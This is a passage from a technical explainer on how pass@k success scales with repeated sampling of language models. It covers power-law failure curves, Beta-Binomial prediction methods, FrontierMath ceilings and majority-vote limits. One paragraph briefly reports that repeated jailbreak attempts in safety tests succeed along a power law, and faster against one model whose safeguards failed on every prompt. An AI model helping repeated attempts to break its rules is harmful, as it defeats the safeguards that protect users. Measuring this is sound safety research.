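Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because if failure falls exponentially on every problem, one might expect the average to do the same. They plotted the Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems separately for each problem. Failure fell exponentially on each one, as it must when attempts are independent and *p* is fixed, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

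### The unsolved problems get harder

The invented test of 100 problems shows why each further attempt adds less. It has 40 problems with *p* = 0.9, 30 with *p* = 0.3, 20 with *p* = 0.02 and 10 with *p* = 0.

| Attempts per problem | Solved on average | Points gained per extra attempt since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | – |
| 2 | 55.7% | 10.3 |
| 4 | 64.3% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71.3% | 1.7 |
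| 16 | 75.4% | 0.52 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.26 |
| 64 | 84.5% | 0.16 |
| 128 | 88.5% | 0.06 |

The curve approaches 90% but never passes it, because ten of the problems are impossible for the model.

The first attempt solves most of the easy problems, so those left for the second attempt are harder overall. On average, 54.6 problems remain after one attempt each: 4 with *p* = 0.9, 21 with *p* = 0.3, 19.6 with *p* = 0.02 and the 10 impossible ones. A second attempt at each solves 3.6 + 6.3 + 0.4 = 10.3 of them. The chance that an attempt succeeds therefore drops from 45% on the first attempt to 10.3/54.6, or 19%, on the second.

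| Failed attempts so far | Left with *p* = 0.9 | Left with *p* = 0.3 | Left with *p* = 0.02 | Left with *p* = 0 | Next-attempt chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 19.6 | 10 | 19% |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 31 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 10 | 1.0% |

After seven failures on a problem, the next attempt has a 3.6% chance of succeeding, although the attempts themselves have not got worse. If the model made an eighth attempt at all 100 problems, including those it had already solved, it would still get 45.4 right on average. The chance is lower only because the set of problems that still need an attempt has changed.

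*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures. This chance is the average success rate *p* across the problems still unsolved. The share of those problems at each *p* is the original share multiplied by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that such a problem is still unsolved, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

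The same calculation applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the problem was drawn at random from this test, seven failures are good evidence that it is one of the hard ones, and 3.6% is the right estimate of the chance that the eighth attempt succeeds. That figure is an average over very different problems. About one in twelve of the problems still unsolved after seven attempts has a 30% chance on every attempt, and a third have no chance at all.

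### When the average follows a power law

Excluding the ten impossible problems, the number still unsolved in the example falls by between 22% and 28% with every doubling from 1 attempt to 32. A power law with an exponent of 0.4 falls by 24% with every doubling, so three groups of problems, each with its own exponential, can approximate a power law quite well over this range. But the next two doublings cut the number by 48% and 73%, because by then only the problems with *p* = 0.02 are left and the fall is exponential again. For the power law to continue, the test would need another group with a smaller *p*, then another with a smaller *p* still.

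Schaeffer and colleagues turned this requirement into a theorem. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of problems at success rate *p*, meaning how tightly problems cluster around that rate. If *f*(*p*) is close to *C* · *p*ᵃ⁻¹ for small *p*, where *C* and *a* are positive constants, then the failure rate is close to *C* · Γ(*a*) · *k*⁻ᵃ for large *k*. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(*a*) is a constant. Conversely, under mild conditions, a failure rate that falls as *k*⁻ᵃ requires a density of this form near *p* = 0. The conditions rule out a group of problems with *p* exactly 0 and a density that fluctuates wildly near *p* = 0.

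When *a* is below 1, the density grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so problems are concentrated there. With *a* = 0.3, half as many problems have *p* below 0.001 as have *p* below 0.01, although the range is ten times narrower. When *a* is 1, the density is flat near zero. The simplest example is a test with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, where the failure rate after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1).

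The proof of the first half has three steps:

1. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ *f*(*p*) over all *p* from 0 to 1.
2. For large *k*, only problems with *p* up to a small multiple of 1/*k* matter. After 1,000 attempts, a problem with *p* = 0.01 has a 0.004% chance of remaining unsolved, and one with *p* = 0.0001 has a 90% chance. In this range (1 − *p*)ᵏ is very close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, and *f*(*p*) is close to *C* · *p*ᵃ⁻¹.
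3. Substituting *u* = *kp* takes *k* out of the integral as a factor of *k*⁻ᵃ. What remains is *C* times the integral of *u*ᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵘ, and that integral is the definition of Γ(*a*).

The converse holds because the problems still unsolved after *k* attempts are roughly those with *p* below 1/*k*. If the number of unsolved problems halves whenever *k* grows tenfold, the number with *p* below 1/*k* must halve too.

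The Beta distribution is a convenient model of how *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, varies across problems. Its density is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* failures, the unsolved problems still follow a Beta distribution, with *b* replaced by *b* + *n*, so the average chance of success on the next attempt is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7, this chance is 30% on the first attempt, 15% after one failure, 3% after nine and 0.3% after 99. The share of problems still unsolved is 38% after ten attempts, 19% after 100 and 9.7% after 1,000.

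Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, found that a Beta distribution of success rates across problems fit Brown and colleagues' curves well for several models and tasks, with an exponent of about 0.35. Meir and colleagues explain why the Beta form works even if the original distribution had a different shape. As failed attempts accumulate, only problems with success rates near zero remain unsolved, and any distribution that initially follows a power law near zero comes to resemble a Beta distribution.

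To see how the pool of unsolved problems changes in a real test, Meir and colleagues also collected 100 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of the 164 Python problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. They replayed these attempts in rounds, with one attempt per round at every problem still unsolved. If the Beta account is right, the number of attempts needed per newly solved problem should rise by a constant 1/*a* each round. It rose linearly over the first 15 rounds, by about three attempts per round, which gives an exponent of 0.34. The failure rate at large *k* gave the same figure. After 15 rounds, too few problems were left for a reliable count.

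### What it costs to halve the failure rate

Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by *m* multiplies the failure rate by *m*⁻ᵃ. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many attempts, a factor that *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses to show how slowly further sampling reduces failures. For *a* = 0.3, the factor is about 10. If ten attempts leave 20% of the problems unsolved, reaching 10% takes about 100 attempts and reaching 5% takes about 1,000. If the failure rate fell exponentially instead, each halving would take the same few additional attempts.

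Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many attempts are needed. For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents that rise with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving the negative logarithm of pass@k therefore takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. These fits are approximate. For Pythia-160M, the fitted formula gives a pass@k of 0.14% with one attempt and 61% with 10,000, while the measured values were 0.27% and 57%.

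Brown and colleagues had noticed that models from the same family appeared to trace the same S-shaped curve, shifted sideways, when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic axis. That would happen if a better model multiplied every small success rate by the same factor, because tripling a small *p* has almost the same effect as tripling *k*. But a sideways shift leaves the exponent unchanged, so the rising Pythia exponents suggest that the pattern is only approximate and that larger models gain most on the hardest problems.

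Training may change the exponent too. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simple linear model that can be solved exactly. Its exponent grows with the amount of training data, then levels off at a limit set by the number of very hard problems. Up to that limit, each later halving takes fewer attempts as training increases. The setup differs greatly from a language model because the prediction stays fixed while the target varies from attempt to attempt. Levi argues that this difference affects the constants but not the exponent.

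### Curves that do not follow a power law

The theorem also predicts when there should be no power law. If all the problems are equally hard, the average failure rate is a single exponential. If *p* varies but never drops below some minimum, such as 0.05, the failure rate still falls at least exponentially, because even the hardest problems are soon solved. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to densities that vanish very quickly near zero, for example in proportion to exp(−1/*p*). The failure rate then falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

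Some measured curves are also exceptions. Brown and colleagues' formula fit poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs in MiniF2F-MATH, and the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, so there was no curve to fit. In safety tests, where researchers try repeatedly to make a model break its rules, success against most models followed a power law, but it rose faster than that against one model whose safeguards failed on every prompt.

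On a test with a fixed list of problems, a power law can hold only over some range of *k*. With enough attempts, the hardest solvable problem dominates and the fall becomes exponential, as in the invented test. A limited number of attempts is also not enough to determine the exact shape of the pile-up near zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that this makes it risky to extend a curve beyond the data.

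It is also unclear why so many tests have the right kind of pile-up. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers aim for a wide range of difficulty and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. Neither explanation guarantees that the next test will behave the same way.

### Three causes of a flattening curve

The share of problems solved can level off as attempts increase because the remaining problems are harder, because some problems have no chance of being solved (*p* = 0), or because the attempts themselves get worse. If the remaining problems are only harder, more attempts still help, but each additional solution takes more of them. More attempts don't help with problems where *p* = 0, which need a better model, a different prompt or a corrected answer key. If the attempts are getting worse, the retry method needs to change.

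Problems that the model can never solve limit how high its success rate can rise. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a failure rate that follows a power law is a straight line, but impossible problems make the line level off. Levi's 2024 formula accounts for this by multiplying the success rate curve by the highest share of problems that the model could ever solve.

Results from Decugis and colleagues may show such a bend. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 454 programming problems before and after reinforcement learning.

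| Attempts per problem | Unsolved before training | Unsolved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| 200 | 27.5% | 15.0% |

Before training, going from one attempt to ten cut the share of unsolved problems by 26%, and going from ten to 100 cut it by 33%. After training, the first step cut it by 39% and the second by 30%, and the last 100 attempts gained only 1.3 points. During training, most problems had success rates close to 0 or close to 1. This fits a model that has become reliable on most problems and almost never solves the rest. It does not prove that any problem is impossible for the model, since a problem with a success rate of 0.0001 would probably still be unsolved after 200 attempts.

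It is harder to tell from a curve whether attempts are getting worse. In the 2024 paper, Levi also derived nearly the same shape from the opposite assumption, that every problem has the same chance of failure but the attempts depend on one another, so each new one counts for less. The *i*th attempt is worth 1/*i*^κ of an independent attempt, where the constant κ (kappa) sets how quickly the value declines. If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 1, 100 attempts are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 7.5.

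With κ = 1 and a 70% chance of failure per independent attempt, the failure rate is 16% after 100 attempts, 6.9% after 1,000 and 3.0% after 10,000. It falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in attempts, which makes it a power law with an exponent of 0.36. All the problems in this example are equally hard, but nobody could tell that from the curve alone.

Levi tested the idea on a small image model that tried repeatedly to reproduce 400 pictures of clothing. The errors were correlated across attempts, and the formula matched the success curves well. However, the measure of correlation averages over all the pictures, so a picture that is hard on every attempt raises it even if the attempts are independent. The result therefore doesn't show that one attempt affected another.

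Bay and Yearick separated the effect of attempts influencing one another from the effect of problem difficulty. They used records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempting 500 MATH problems in five sessions, with 256 attempts per problem in each session. If the attempts in a session influenced one another, a problem's success rate should vary between sessions more than chance would explain. On a scale from 0 (no extra variation) to 1 (each session entirely right or entirely wrong), the extra variation was 0.0007. The results of two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40 across the test, but nearly all of that came from the problem's difficulty. The comparison would miss a decline that was identical in every session, although attempts made without access to one another's output have no obvious way of producing one.

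When the curve flattens for independent retries, it is a sign that the remaining problems are harder or impossible. With follow-up retries, the curve can also flatten because the model repeats earlier mistakes that are still in its context.

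## Predicting success beyond the attempts already made

The unbiased estimator gives pass@k only for values of *k* up to the number of attempts at each problem. A tester who has made 16 attempts at each of 100 problems can report pass@16, but measuring pass@1,000 would take 100,000 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 per attempt on CWE-bench, and at that price 100,000 attempts would cost $185,000. Researchers therefore try to predict pass@k for large *k* from fewer attempts, both for hard problems and for rare failures among millions of uses.

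### How a trend can mislead

The invented test of 100 problems shows how predictions can go wrong. The last column gives the points gained by the latest doubling of attempts, calculated before rounding.

| Attempts per problem | Solved on average | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | – |
| 2 | 55.7% | 10.3 |
| 4 | 64.3% | 8.7 |
| 8 | 71.3% | 6.9 |
| 16 | 75.4% | 4.2 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 4.1 |
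| 64 | 84.5% | 5.0 |
| 128 | 88.5% | 4.0 |

Up to 16 attempts, the gain shrinks by about two points with each doubling, but the next two doublings add 4.1 and 5.0 points, and the curve eventually climbs to 90%. A tester who stopped at 16 and extrapolated the trend would expect gains of 2.1 and 0.1 points and a plateau just below 78%. Most of the early gains come from the 30 problems with *p* = 0.3, which are nearly all solved by the 16th attempt. Most of the 20 problems with *p* = 0.02 are first solved later.

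A straight line on logarithmic axes, by contrast, overestimates success at large numbers of attempts. The formula that Brown and colleagues used, when fitted to the results for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, predicts 85.2% success at 64 attempts, close to the true 84.5%. At 1,000 attempts it predicts 94%, which is too high because ten of the problems are impossible for the model.

However, the tester knows the number of successes on each problem as well as the average curve. After 16 attempts, about 25 problems have no success and about five have exactly one. A problem with *p* = 0.3 has only a 2% chance of exactly one success in 16 attempts, so most of those five must be much harder. The 25 probably include more problems like them. Newer prediction methods use these counts.

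### Three methods and their errors

The straight-line method estimates pass@k for every *k* up to the number of attempts made. It then plots the negative logarithm of pass@k against *k* on logarithmic axes, fits a line by least squares and extends it. The slope gives the exponent of the power law.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists four faults in this kind of fit. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. Some points are noisier than others, but least squares gives them equal weight. The true curve may not be a power law. Or it may become one only at large *k*, in which case the line follows an early trend that does not last.

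Schaeffer and colleagues, whose theorem ties the power law to the pile-up of problems near *p* = 0, proposed fitting that pile-up instead of the curve. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make the same number of attempts at every problem and record the share that succeed.
2. Choose a family of distributions for *p*, such as a Beta distribution with an adjustable maximum. They needed the maximum because on some tests even the easiest problem had a success rate of only 0.01 or 0.1.
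3. Divide the possible success rates into bins and choose the parameters under which the observed number of problems in each bin is most likely. Problems with no success go into the lowest bin, since their true rates are too small to measure.
4. Average 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the fitted distribution to get pass@k for any *k*.

On synthetic data with a known exponent, the method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, and the method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. The real data had no known exponent to compare with, but the two methods agreed closely on the Pythia results when both used all 10,000 attempts per problem.

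Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning introduces its own error. They simulated 10,000 problems with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and made 100 attempts at each. The fitted distribution had too many problems with success rates near zero, and its predictions were too low at large *k*.

Their alternative is the Beta-Binomial fit, which needs no bins. If *p* follows a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the chance of seeing *s* successes in *n* attempts at a problem is

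C(*n*, *s*) · B(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's probabilities add up to 1. The method multiplies these chances over all the problems and picks the *a* and *b* that make the product largest. A problem with no success needs no special treatment, because the formula works for *s* = 0. It also works when *n* differs from problem to problem, and Kazdan and colleagues exploit this by spending more attempts on hard problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts.

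This rule exists because more data on easy problems barely changes the prediction. Whether *p* is 0.25 or 0.75, the model is practically certain to solve the problem within 1,000 attempts. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues calculated that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹. This is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*), so for pass@1,000 the most useful problems to sample are those that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

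The comparison used the records of 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, along with similar records from safety tests. Given a small part of each record, the Beta-Binomial fit with extra sampling predicted the full result most accurately. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was at most about a third as large.

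The comparison is unfair to the straight line, though. The equations in Kazdan and colleagues' paper fit a line to the logarithm of pass@k itself, whereas Brown and colleagues' formula uses a power law for the negative logarithm. That formula can never exceed 100%, but the line often did, and Kazdan and colleagues had to cap it there. On the invented test, the same kind of line fitted to the same five points passes 100% before the 64th attempt.

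A simulation separates the effect of the fit from that of the extra sampling. It used 256 attempts, an average of four per problem, to predict pass@1,000 on 64 problems with evenly spread success rates. The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts at every problem | Extra attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 | 5 |
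| Beta-Binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This test suits the Beta-Binomial fit perfectly, because an even spread is a Beta distribution with *a* = *b* = 1. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not determine how much the extra sampling contributed. They also note that even unlimited data would not guarantee a correct prediction, because the real spread of difficulty might not follow a Beta distribution.

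### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Pranav Singh and Prashant Singh, 2026) examines how much a prediction depends on the data and how much on the assumed shape of the difficulty spread. The answer depends on the spread's moments. The first moment is the average of *p* over the problems, the second is the average of *p*², the third is the average of *p*³, and so on. Since *p*³ is the chance that three attempts all succeed, the third moment equals pass^3.

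Pass@k depends on the first *k* moments of the distribution of success rates across problems. If the first three are *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, then pass@2 is 2*m*₁ − *m*₂ and pass@3 is 3*m*₁ − 3*m*₂ + *m*₃. Each moment is the probability that a given number of attempts at a problem all succeed, so a tester with 16 attempts per problem can estimate the first 16 moments, but the data don't determine the higher ones.

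Two small tests of 32 problems show the consequence.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 16 problems at 0.25, 16 at 0.75 | 4 problems at 0, 24 at 0.5, 4 at 1 |
| Average number with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three attempts | 7, 9, 9, 7 | 7, 9, 9, 7 |
| Pass@3 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Pass@20 | 99.8% | 87.5% |

Three attempts per problem are not enough to distinguish test A from test B, however many problems each test contains. Even with 32 million problems per test, both would have the same 7 : 9 : 9 : 7 split between problems solved zero, one, two and three times. A fourth attempt at every problem would separate them slightly, leaving 16.0% of the problems unsolved in test A and 17.2% in test B.

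Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts. One has success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its failure rate follows a power law at large *k*. The other has finitely many success rates, all above zero, so its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Sixty-four attempts per problem give identical counts for both, so the counts alone can't establish whether the curve follows a power law.

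To see how much this matters on real tests, Singh and Singh took success rates from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated how often each number of successes in 16 attempts would occur if the test had unlimited problems with the same spread of success rates. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with those results.

| Test and model | Failure rate at 16 attempts | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Range left open by 16 attempts | Highest divided by lowest |
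|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |

The factor of over 2,600 corresponds to a pass@1,000 between 92.4% and almost 100%. That range is under eight points, so for someone who cares about pass@k, the gap is smaller than the factor suggests. CodeContests has the smallest factor but a range of 27 points. The factor is the relevant figure for someone counting rare failures.

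With 64 attempts per problem, the ranges become very narrow. For the smaller model on MATH, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts would have to lie between 6.6% and 6.8%. But this assumes that the tester knows the counts exactly, which would take an unlimited number of problems. Real tests have one or two hundred, which adds uncertainty. Singh and Singh also give a cautious interval that accounts for this uncertainty and uses only the share of problems with no success. For the smaller model on MATH with 16 attempts, that interval typically runs from practically zero to 42%.

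A Beta-Binomial fit to 64 attempts per problem predicted failure rates on MATH and CodeContests between 6% and 43% higher than the central estimates for 1,000 attempts. On GSM8K, it predicted 0.001% when the estimate was 0.21%, and even the low end of that estimate's uncertainty range was more than 85 times the prediction. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from a single problem that the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model's success rate on each of the other 126 problems was above 0.2, and a smooth curve fitted to such results assigns almost no probability to a problem that hard.

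This fit did not use Kazdan and colleagues' extra sampling, which suits this case. The hard problem was solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, or about once every 770, while the others need fewer than five attempts per success. Because their method picks the problem with the fewest successes, it would have given the hard problem several thousand of the 8,128 attempts instead of 64. The tester could then have estimated the problem's chance of being solved within 1,000 attempts directly, without assuming any curve.

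### FrontierMath as a test case

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI tried to find where a measured success rate levels off as attempts increase. The study covered the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers of FrontierMath. Their answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points |
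|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. Epoch AI extended this trend, which allowed about half a point of further gain, and estimated that GPT-5's success rate would level off below 50%. On the invented test, the same reasoning underestimated the maximum success rate by 12 points.

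But Epoch AI also checked directly by making 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. The same check would have exposed the mistake on the invented test. About half of the problems still unsolved there after 32 attempts have *p* = 0.02, so 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems would be expected to solve four or five of them. So there was probably no large hidden group of problems on which GPT-5 had a success rate of around 1% or 2%.

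The check was less likely to detect smaller success rates. If all ten problems had *p* = 0.001, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Epoch AI would still call this problem within reach, even though the model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it. The ten problems were also harder than a fair sample of GPT-5's failures, because Epoch AI chose only from problems that no other model had solved either.

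Epoch AI pooled all 127 of its runs, across every model, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only one of these systems with web search, solved 14 such problems. To estimate how high the pooled total could go, Epoch AI extended the trends for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which added seven percentage points, and assumed another six for all the other models together. This gave a ceiling of 70%, assuming none of the gains overlapped. Epoch AI described this last part as guesswork.

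Some of the apparent ceiling came from errors in the test. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered cautious. Its June 2026 correction, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, changed 123 of the 300 problems in these tiers and removed five more. A wrong answer key makes a problem unsolvable, though some other errors do not. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable.

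### One model's ceiling and AI's ceiling

Even a perfect prediction of GPT-5's curve would not apply to a new model, because the curve depends on the success rate for each problem, and those rates differ between models. Before the correction, GPT-5.2 scored 40.7% on the lower three tiers and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, according to the commentary site Garry's List. GPT-5.4 Pro's score was higher than GPT-5's after 32 attempts, and at least as high as the ceiling that Epoch AI had estimated for GPT-5.

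The clearest evidence comes from Tier 4, which is harder than the problems in the 2025 study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports scores on the corrected Tier 4 of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These are each model's best results at any reasoning-effort setting. The correction left 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra missed one. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved the last unsolved problem, so models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own.

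OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which could have helped its models. In an earlier result, however, GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could access, compared with 55% of those Epoch AI had withheld, a difference that could be due to chance.

Problems that some model has solved once are still a useful guide to what the next model will solve. Epoch AI reported that in one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that earlier models had solved, plus four that no model had solved before. No earlier model's curve could have predicted which four it would add.

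Epoch AI has since tested models on unsolved mathematics problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 important open questions posed by Paul Erdős and selected by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 per attempt. Further attempts raised the total to five.

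| Problem | Successful attempts | Solved in the one-attempt test |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | No |

The extra attempts had larger budgets and varying agent setups, so the increase from two to five is not a pass@k curve. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the one-attempt test.

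All 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems failed. If every problem had a 1% success rate, that many attempts would all fail 18% of the time. Most of the problems had only two to five attempts each, and even a problem with a 30% success rate would go unsolved after three attempts about a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra may therefore already be able to solve a few of the 63 with more attempts.

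## Picking the right answer from many attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, but users usually need one answer. They can keep the most frequent answer, keep the one a scoring model rates highest, or accept the first one that passes some tests. All of these methods can do much better than a single attempt, but with enough attempts their accuracy stops improving and can even fall.

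### Majority vote

A majority vote returns the most common answer among the attempts, even if fewer than half of them gave it. It needs no checker, but the answers must be in a form that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is of little use for essays or programs, because two correct responses rarely have the same text.

With enough attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, and Bay and Yearick both prove this from the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The argument has four steps:

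1. Let A be the model's most likely answer and B any other answer.
2. Keep a running score. An attempt adds 1 if it gives A, subtracts 1 if it gives B, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The expected change per attempt is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which is positive.
3. By the law of large numbers, the score divided by the number of attempts approaches this positive value. The score therefore becomes positive at some point and stays positive, which means that A is ahead of B for good.
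4. If the number of possible answers is finite, so is the number of rivals, and after enough attempts A is ahead of them all.

The proof holds whether the most likely answer is right or wrong. As the number of attempts grows, the vote's chance of being right on a problem therefore approaches 1 if the model's most likely answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, unless two answers are exactly tied for most likely. Across a test, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the most likely answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

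The vote settles faster when A has a larger lead, *g*, which is the gap in probability between A and its closest rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this rival is level or ahead after *n* attempts is at most exp(−*ng*²/2). This bound falls to 1% after 58 attempts if the lead is 40 percentage points, and after 922 if it is 10 points. The bound is cautious, so fewer attempts may be enough, but halving the lead still roughly quadruples the number needed.

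### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its attempts give wrong answers that never repeat. If a random draw settles ties, the chances are as follows.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 20% |
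| 100 | almost 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

A vote among ten attempts is right slightly more often than a single attempt. An answer that appears only once loses as soon as another answer has two votes, so the scattered errors drop out. That leaves the right answer, which appears in 30% of attempts, and one wrong answer, which appears in 40%. With more attempts, the wrong answer almost always gets more votes. After 1,000 attempts the vote is practically certain to be wrong, although about 300 of the attempts gave the right answer.

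If the two percentages were swapped, the vote would be right 65% of the time with ten attempts and 88% with 100, even though most attempts would be wrong. Voting can help a lot on problems that a model usually fails, as long as its errors are spread across different answers. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so the right answer needs more than half of the attempts to win. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) covers this case, in which the vote's ceiling is the share of problems with a success rate above one half, plus half of any problems at exactly one half.

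### What voting gains on real tests

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer from their 10,000 attempts per problem: a majority vote, the answer with the highest score from a scoring model, and a vote weighted by those scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement by any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

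The model got about 27% of these problems right with one attempt, so choosing among attempts helped. Nearly all the benefit came from the first 100 attempts, and the next 9,900 added about one percentage point.

A better checker could narrow this gap, because the model seems to have reached its right answers mostly by sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 GSM8K answers that matched the answer key and found it sound in 96 of them. Three of the other nine were answers to the question with the wrong answer key. Most of the reasoning was sound even on questions that the model rarely got right.

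Bay and Yearick found a similar plateau in the MATH records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model's single-attempt score was about 27%. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then barely improved, while pass@k rose to 88% by 256 attempts. The model succeeded more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the correct answers from voting therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, but with errors scattered enough that the right answer was still the most common.

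Voting accuracy levels off at a higher point for a stronger model on easier problems. On GSM8K, Bay and Yearick report that it levelled off at 87% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 97% for the 70-billion-parameter one, while pass@k was close to 100% for both.

Newer models that reason at length can gain from more votes. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 such models. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, voting became more accurate between 10 and 100 attempts on all four tests. The Llama-3.2 model leveled off after fewer attempts. Close votes between two answers would produce such late gains.

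Komiyama and colleagues also raised the limit of voting accuracy by pooling votes from different models. On AIME 2025, the limit was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for a model from Nvidia, but a weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%. This is slight evidence, since the test has 30 problems and the mixture solved only one more than the better model alone, but the mechanism is sound. Suppose two models each give the right answer 40% of the time and a favourite wrong answer 45% of the time, but their favourite wrong answers differ. Voting among either model's attempts alone picks its favourite wrong answer. If half of the attempts come from each model, the right answer still gets 40% of the votes, while each favourite wrong answer gets only 22.5%.

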